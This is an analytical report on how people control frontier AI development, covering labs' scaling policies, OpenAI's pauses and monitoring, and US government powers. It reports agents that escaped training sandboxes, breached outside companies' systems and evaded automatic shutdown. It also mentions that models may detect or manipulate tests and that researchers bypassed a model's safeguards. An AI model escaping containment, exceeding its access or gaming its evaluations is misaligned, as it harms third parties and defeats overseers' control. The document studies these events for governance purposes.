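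Somebody still has to choose the six questions and decide what counts as an answer. The paper acknowledges that such a rule moves discretion without removing it. A company that keeps its own clocks can also start the building clock late or declare a review finished early, so the paper calls for an outside supervisor to eventually keep the clocks.

Developers can take months to recognise a problem with their AI systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026 and communicated between runs that should have stayed separate. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised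 traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 40% during a two-month delay.

A stop that takes 35 seconds helps only once someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape and the pause began the same day, so the company seems to have since become quicker at detecting problems. But one incident can't show how long detection usually takes, and an unexpected internet connection is probably much easier to recognise than a gradual change in a model's capabilities or goals.

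### From a single system to an industry

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs, such as sandboxes, programmed limits and shutdown procedures. They use "oversight" for measures that either happen afterwards or belong to policy and governance, including audits, incident reports and liability. Much of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call institutional control would therefore count as oversight.

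They all agree that finding a problem doesn't prevent it, and this matters more than their choice of words. Testers who attack Heron to look for weaknesses may discover its hacking ability, but someone still has to keep Heron off the network. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that people can control every system they might build. A car's fuel injector works far too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers can control it because they understand it well enough to set its limits beforehand. Nobody understands frontier models that well, and they may pose risks that nobody has thought to list.

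Philosophers have developed a more demanding account of control, originally for autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts, and would behave differently if those were different.
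- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Their example of failed tracking is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

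These conditions were designed for single systems, but the tracking test also works well for an industry. If strong evidence appeared that the next generation of models would cause a catastrophe, an industry under human control would slow down or change course. An industry that slows only when chips or money run short resembles the wolf classifier. It might happen to move at a safe speed, but its speed wouldn't depend on whether it was safe. OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that a single company can respond to reasons of this kind, but the staff letter about the lack of tools for pacing development suggests that the industry as a whole cannot.

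Tracing applies to AI development mainly as a warning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it. The same could easily happen between a company's engineers, who know how weak their tests are, and ministers, who believe the tests are conclusive.

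Other parts of the account don't apply to AI development. The designers of a self-driving car can change its surroundings as well as the car, for example by giving it a separate lane to keep it away from cyclists. Nobody designs an industry this way, and a developer can avoid one country's restrictions by moving to another. Each company might also satisfy both conditions for every model it builds while competition pushes them all to a speed that none of them chose. Nobody could then trace that speed to a person who understood it and accepted responsibility for it.

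The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that even when people know which reasons are relevant, those reasons may not favour any one course of action. This is already a problem for a car whose passenger is in a hurry. It is harder for AI development, where the relevant people include patients who hope for new medicines and people who fear extinction. Better engineering won't settle how to weigh their reasons against each other.

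### Speed, direction and whether to build at all

A system can be under meaningful human control and still be used for bad purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. People could likewise control the speed of AI development without controlling where it leads.

Control over speed means deciding when the next step may happen. Control over direction means deciding which capabilities developers pursue, such as software that helps doctors read scans or agents that do AI research autonomously. Control over whether to build includes the option of never making a particular kind of system. A regulator who can delay Egret for three months, but must approve it when the reviewers finish, controls only its speed. A government that forbids only autonomous AI researchers influences direction, but companies remain free to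 race in other directions.

The three questions mostly concern speed and individual decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who controls the speed, without asking anyone to slow down. Manheim and Homewood say that supervision cannot settle whether people should develop certain applications at all, and they leave that question to broader risk management and public discussion. A company could therefore answer all three questions perfectly and still build something that most people would have refused if asked.

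### Six conditions and a partial standard

For people to control AI development, and not just individual models, six conditions would have to hold:

1. Authority: identifiable people can stop a step in development, and they answer for failing to do so when they should.
2. Information: they can see enough, including work inside companies before release, to recognise a problem and know what to do about it.
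3. Time: they can find out and act before the outcome is fixed.
4. Independence: they don't stand to lose their pay or position by saying no.
5. Reach: their decisions bind every developer able to take the same step, wherever it is.
6. Legitimacy: they hold their power on terms that the people affected have accepted and can change.

The requirements of authority, information, time and independence come from Rosenbacke and colleagues. Embedded evaluators mainly provide information, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor with the power to stop work. They acknowledge that reach is a problem, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company facing a costly stop might withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Reach also affects information. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify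 every emerging pattern. The requirement of legitimacy responds to the unsettled question of whose reasons count.

No technology has met all six conditions. Swiss supervisors had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but they never used their strongest power before it collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites, but the treaty covered only those two countries. People still reasonably say that societies control banking and aviation, so a standard that even these industries fail might seem useless for telling a good arrangement for AI from a bad one.

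That objection is convincing if the list is a pass-or-fail test, but less so if people use it to compare arrangements and demand more control where more is at stake. Sterz and colleagues make a similar allowance for single systems. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that staff can overrule it. Aviation can also tolerate some failures because investigators study each crash and regulators change the rules before the next one. If an AI disaster would be irreversible, people would have no such chance to learn and would need more control over AI than they have ever had over aircraft. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous in this way could consistently accept less control.

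There are ways to measure partial success. Manheim and Homewood propose a five-level scale for the supervision of AI systems. At the bottom, a team has not defined its risks or measured whether its safeguards address them. At the top, it covers all the risks it has identified, along with those that others have disclosed in similar systems, and publishes its safeguards before even internal use. They also suggest a simple calculation, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If supervisors watch 90% of risky activity, detect half the problems in it and fix 80% of those, they deal with 36% of the total:

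0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

Watching everything would raise the result only to 40%, whereas detecting 90% of the problems would raise it to about 65%. Authority, information and time seem to combine in a similar way, because a regulator with unlimited power to stop a model has no control over how its developer uses it internally if nobody reports that use until release. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly concludes that meaningful control of a single system requires technical design, institutions and human skill together.

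Independence, reach and legitimacy allow for more compromise. An examiner paid from an industry-wide fund is more independent than one on the company's payroll, even if both hope to work in the industry later. A rule that binds only the leading companies still controls the frontier as long as everyone else is well behind. An illegitimate authority can also stop a dangerous model, although it would be odd to call that control by humanity.

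A reasonable partial standard would therefore require authority, information and time for irreversible steps, and allow imperfect independence, reach and legitimacy while people work to improve them. Somewhat encouragingly, Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they collected, from quarantine to the financial audit, began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They chose the examples to illustrate their argument, so this is weak evidence that AI governance will develop in the same way. They also expect companies to publish fluent answers that nobody can check, and markets to behave as if someone had dealt with the problem. To guard against that, anyone who accepts a partial arrangement should state which of the six conditions it still fails.

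## What happened when companies set their own stopping points

AI companies wrote if-then commitments before any law required them to. Their record is the best available evidence on whether developers can set their own stopping points. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop even if its competitors continued. A few months later, OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced work after its AI agents escaped the environments where it was training and testing them.

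### Threshold, test, safeguard, pause

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them through one extended example in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The example is about the danger of an AI model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert could.

The developer first sets a threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

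Next, the developer needs a test. Ideally, researchers would give the model to one group of novices, give another group only textbooks and search engines, and compare how many succeeded. Nobody can safely run that experiment. Researchers can instead set people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which costs less. A model that does badly on the quiz is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that does well might still be useless to someone doing the laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once a model seems close to the tripwire.

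His example requires two safeguards. The model must reliably withhold the dangerous advice, even from determined users, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A dedicated team can check the first safeguard by trying to trick the model.

A developer that can't provide these safeguards must not deploy the model, or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing development once warning signs suggest a model is approaching the tripwire. Without the pause, the developer would only be committing to add safeguards when convenient.

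His case for the arrangement is partly political, since people who expect dangerous AI next year and people who never expect it can both accept the same promise. If dangerous AI comes soon, so do the safeguards, and if it never comes, the sceptics have given up little more than the cost of some tests. Models that can't do anything dangerous aren't delayed. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years also knows how long its security staff have to prepare.

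He also saw the early versions as prototypes. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards were practical, auditors and standards bodies would adopt them, and lawmakers could then make them compulsory, possibly within about two years. But he warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that strict companies might lose ground to careless ones. One remedy he described was an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the system was close to building something more capable.

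Some of this has happened as he hoped, though the pause has had a more difficult history. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was the last version before the change. It kept the central promise from 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. One capability threshold closely resembled Karnofsky's weapons example. Two others concerned AI research: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the ability to dramatically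 accelerate AI progress.

Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", which combines the amount of calculation with improvements in algorithms, or whenever six months' worth of other improvements had built up. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. This rule put the burden of proof on the developer, which critics of reactive rules rarely acknowledge.

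The policy also contained a stopping rule. If one of Anthropic's models required ASL-3 security and the company didn't have it yet, Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. In extreme cases it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights. It expected to do either only rarely, because temporary measures could usually provide the same protection.

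Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They also made the final decision on how to interpret any ambiguous passage. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

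Anthropic had already loosened the promise in places. In 2023, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* included a commitment to write the ASL-4 measures before the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with the ASL-4 measures still largely undefined. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company said the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft by a few employees. That may be right, but loosening the standard in the month it took effect doesn't inspire much confidence.

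Even so, the policy's ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to develop filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. The company reports that other developers have since introduced similar filters. Anthropic never had to use the pause to meet the standard, because it could put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

### What version 3 dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict requirements are now mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself against, but it says they are not hard commitments.

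Anthropic still has some commitments to delay, but they now depend on its competitors. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. The table compares what Anthropic would have to do in four situations if its safeguards fell short.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
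|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay, but only while it believes the lead is significant |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor is careless | Pause, unless it uses the escape clause | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how close or careful its competitors are | Pause | No firm commitment, so Anthropic uses its own judgement |

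The bottom row is important because it shows that uncertainty about competitors, which used to favour stopping, now favours carrying on. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could avoid pausing only if a particular rival was creating a serious risk. Version 3.0 commits it to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and frontier companies keep most of that evidence secret from one another.

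Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. One is that thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

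Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to step in, but found the US government more interested in competitiveness and growth. The company also doubts that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

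All three reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful company pauses and the rest don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had abandoned a promise. Karnofsky replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had mistaken a revisable policy for "binding ourselves to the mast". He is right that the text allowed revisions. But the promise was useful to outsiders mainly because it was supposed to hold even when it was hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew it as the company approached the levels at which keeping it would be difficult, and before any rival had forced the change.

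How bad this is depends on what a lone pause would achieve. If several careless companies were a month behind, a pause by Anthropic might reduce the total risk very little. If its rivals were further behind, or if a public halt by a leading company would alarm governments into acting, it might do a lot of good. Anthropic's theory in 2023 relied partly on governments reacting that way. It has now concluded that thresholds don't persuade people, but it had crossed them quietly, with the safeguards already in place. Nobody knows how a government would react if a leading developer announced that it had stopped because it could not make its next model safe.

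Version 3.0 also brought some improvements. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify that risk. These reports cover some internal models too, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could go ahead after informing both bodies. Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's decisions, although the company has promised less about what those decisions will be.

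Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, according to the changelog of version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so someone who relied on the February text in August would have been four versions out of date. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily mean the policy is getting weaker, since Anthropic revises it as it learns and publishes each new version.

### The agents that got out

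OpenAI's experience in 2026 was a harsher test, because its agents broke out and reached Hugging Face's systems. Its engineers saw the first signs in May but understood them only in July. The agents had no instructions to target Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running them with reduced safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking ability.

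An if-then commitment relies on tests to reveal a danger before it hurts anyone, but in this case the harm came partly from the testing. OpenAI didn't conclude until August 7 that one of its models, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company. Either those agents were below the Critical level, which would mean the level was too high to prevent a break-in, or they had reached it and OpenAI found out too late. Both possibilities are evidence against the idea that a threshold gives advance warning.

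The attack on Hugging Face involved compromised accounts on four services and led to a Senate investigation, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). In June, another OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities didn't hear about the incident until September.

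### The August pause

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Immediately after the incident, it had stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

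OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. Work on frontier models slowed considerably but didn't stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) made the same point about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

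OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That is probably true of some of the measures, and the Astra evidence did involve a threshold in the company's existing policy. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have stopped so much work so quickly without the breach.

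OpenAI's most interesting new rule requires staff to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes of an alert that it is a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes this procedure. The alerts come from a new monitoring system, which is meant to send them within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and missed some training and other work in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and that OpenAI has promised not to charge customers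 for it.

Anthropic didn't join the pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. But *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had escaped and reached real outside systems. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. According to the newspaper, Anthropic responded by moving about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and suspending non-essential training.

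### The September pause

The August alarm rule had a real test on September 20, when a model trying to answer a research question reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

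OpenAI's August rule was a good one, and it seems to have covered this run. It gave staff half an hour to rule out a real problem or stop the run. They took about five times as long, even though OpenAI had the information it needed almost at once.

| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First signs of the agents' break-out until OpenAI understood them | About two months |
| Breach of the Australian website until the authorities heard of it | About three months |
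| September escape until the alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| Alert until a person acknowledged it | 3 minutes |
| Acknowledgement until the manual stop | About 2.5 hours |
| Order until a halt, under the system OpenAI described in November | Up to 35 seconds |

OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models until October 1. The company itself chose to pause and set the conditions for restarting, which were to validate its repairs and do more adversarial testing. The pause applied only to internal work, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running. When OpenAI resumed training, it did not continue the run that had escaped. It planned to replace that run with a new one that included more alignment work, and warned that it might need to pause again.

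By late October the company had also decided to cut off all internet access during frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The safeguards it described in November should also stop work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also use the Control Room's 35-second halt.

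If that system had been in place in September, the model would have run for about 19 minutes after its escape instead of nearly three hours, and almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem. But OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown in September, so a new one will deserve trust only once someone outside the company has watched it work.

### Measuring the companies against the standard

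OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a developer has the authority to stop its own work. OpenAI paused twice in two months, accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and didn't wait for its competitors. This weakens the claim that competition keeps any company from stopping alone, though only for short stops. If capability doubled every four months, a complete 11-day halt would leave a company's capability about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, which a leading company can survive. The pause that Anthropic declined to promise might last months or years.

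The pauses are weaker evidence for if-then commitments themselves. The September pause followed an accident rather than a test result, as did much of the August one. An ordinary company with a serious safety problem might have paused even without published thresholds. The thresholds do seem to have helped in Astra's case, because OpenAI had already defined Critical and tightened its safeguards on only preliminary evidence that the model might qualify. Anthropic's thresholds led it to build filters that it might otherwise have put off. Thresholds seem to work best when the response they require is manageable for the company.

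The companies did worst on information. OpenAI's engineers had the signs in May but didn't recognise them, and two of the companies that Anthropic's models reached didn't know it. Outsiders who rely on published reports know even less. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may omit details from its public Risk Reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, although staff with regular clearance can read the full versions.

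The full reports would help outsiders only to the extent that they could trust the tests behind them. Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a company might miss a danger even with complete access to its own models.

Time is a problem even for a company with good intentions. OpenAI has cut some delays from months to minutes, at least for an event as obvious as a model reaching the internet. Anthropic's difficulty with biology is harder to solve, because a careful study took longer than building the next model. A company in that position can either slow down until the study is finished or decide without the answer. Anthropic added safeguards and kept going, which was reasonable for a danger that filters can contain. It's much less clear which safeguards would make it safe to continue without an answer when a model might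 deceive its developers or escape from them.

Neither company's arrangement is close to independent. The executives who decide whether to stop also run businesses that would fall behind competitors if they stopped, and they can rewrite the policy with their board's approval. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but its current policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic chooses them. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. If they conclude that a model is too dangerous to keep developing, they can say so publicly but can't make the company stop.

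## What governments can stop today

American and European officials can now do a fair amount about a frontier AI model that a company wants to sell, but very little about one that it is still building or using in-house. A reviewer hired by Anthropic can only object to a dangerous model, but on June 12, 2026, the US government forced the company to withdraw its two newest models within hours. They stayed off the market for 18 days, but the order did not stop Anthropic from training their successors.

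### Early access by invitation

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

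Every step is optional. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, and section 3(c) rules out treating it as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or do AI research by itself, would fall outside it unless the model was also good at breaking into computers. And because the 30 days count back from a release, they would never apply if a company kept the imaginary model Heron for its own engineers.

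The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short. Thirty days may be enough to see whether a model can break into a test network, but it would not have been enough for the long Anthropic-supported laboratory trial on biological weapons.

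Developers have reasons to dislike the arrangement too. Officials need only share their assessments "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. The legal blog WSGR Data Advisor points out that a developer would therefore struggle to contest a finding that its model is covered.

Trump probably couldn't have made early access compulsory by himself. An analysis in Just Security argues that a permit system would need a statute, and that courts would immediately block one without plausible legal backing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive about what Trump's order contains. Any compulsory system would need a government test of when a model has become dangerous, and the order starts building one. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) notes that the voluntary review closely resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked on his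 first day back in office.

The result is hard to assess because the public can't read it. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In September, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments could matter soon because, the day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for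 access to Mythos, one of the company's strongest models.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

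After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

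Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but Commerce Department researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong, and the government did not publish a case of its own. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter either. The public read it only when Bloomberg printed it four days later.

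On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, with staff and computing power for joint testing. Some of this built on existing cooperation, but Anthropic made these promises while the government controlled whether it could sell its best products. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that the company no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and both models returned the next day.

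The episode complicates the usual criticism of reactive rules. Officials acted only after the model was on sale and someone had reported a problem, but their action put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The model stayed off the market while the company tried to show that it was safe enough. Critics of reactive rules generally want developers to carry that burden, though presumably not because of an unpublished concern about one bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses.

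### Why the order might not survive in court

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" requirement. Export rules normally say which goods and uses need a licence, but this tool lets officials write confidentially to a single company to say that it now needs one. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with how the department used it here.

The letter cited a rule about military intelligence work in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, and it didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

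A more basic problem is that answering a prompt may not be an export. The rules treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" it. Someone using Fable gets answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Officials have previously treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

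The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival collects huge numbers of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. If a foreign company can copy much of a model this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. But an engineer can also work backwards from finished software to something like its source code, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exclude finished software. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for models but not for software.

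None of this helps Anthropic's foreign employees much, because someone who works directly with a model's weights probably does receive the technology itself. The department therefore had a stronger legal case for restricting those employees than for cutting off customers. Even so, export law gives the government only limited control over internal use, because it sorts people by nationality. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic's American engineers could have kept using Mythos to help build the next model.

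Officials had no obviously better law available. The Biden administration had planned to put model weights on the list of controlled goods, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. The president's emergency economic powers extend to some cloud services, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them, and a model's answers arguably fall under that exemption. A legal technology company challenged the June directive in court on June 23. The controls ended a week later, but the same arguments could be used against the next order.

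Export controls are also a poor fit for open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work after a model is published, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. These limits matter because publishing weights is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

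### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the government intervened at Anthropic, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

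OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and the people who defend computer networks. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

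No published rule triggered the request. The framework under the executive order did not exist yet, and OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's if-then policy would have allowed general sale with the planned safeguards, so the government was more cautious than that policy required. The government delayed general sale without a legal order, for less than two weeks.

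### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But he thinks that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees what happened to Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that might turn down a polite request.

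The administration can point to section 3(c), which disclaims any such system. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has also described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. If a company refused a request, that would settle the matter fairly quickly. But OpenAI complied with its request, and Anthropic obeyed its order while disputing it, so nobody outside the government knows what consequences a refusal would bring.

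Conner has the stronger argument on release. The June 12 letter was literally a licence requirement, and OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline. It would have been strange for OpenAI to ignore that. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes licensing bearable for applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a clear way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and applied after the fact.

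The government's power is also limited to release. Neither company needed permission to train its model or to let its American staff use it. A full licensing system could cover those steps, so "de facto licensing" makes the government's power sound broader than it is.

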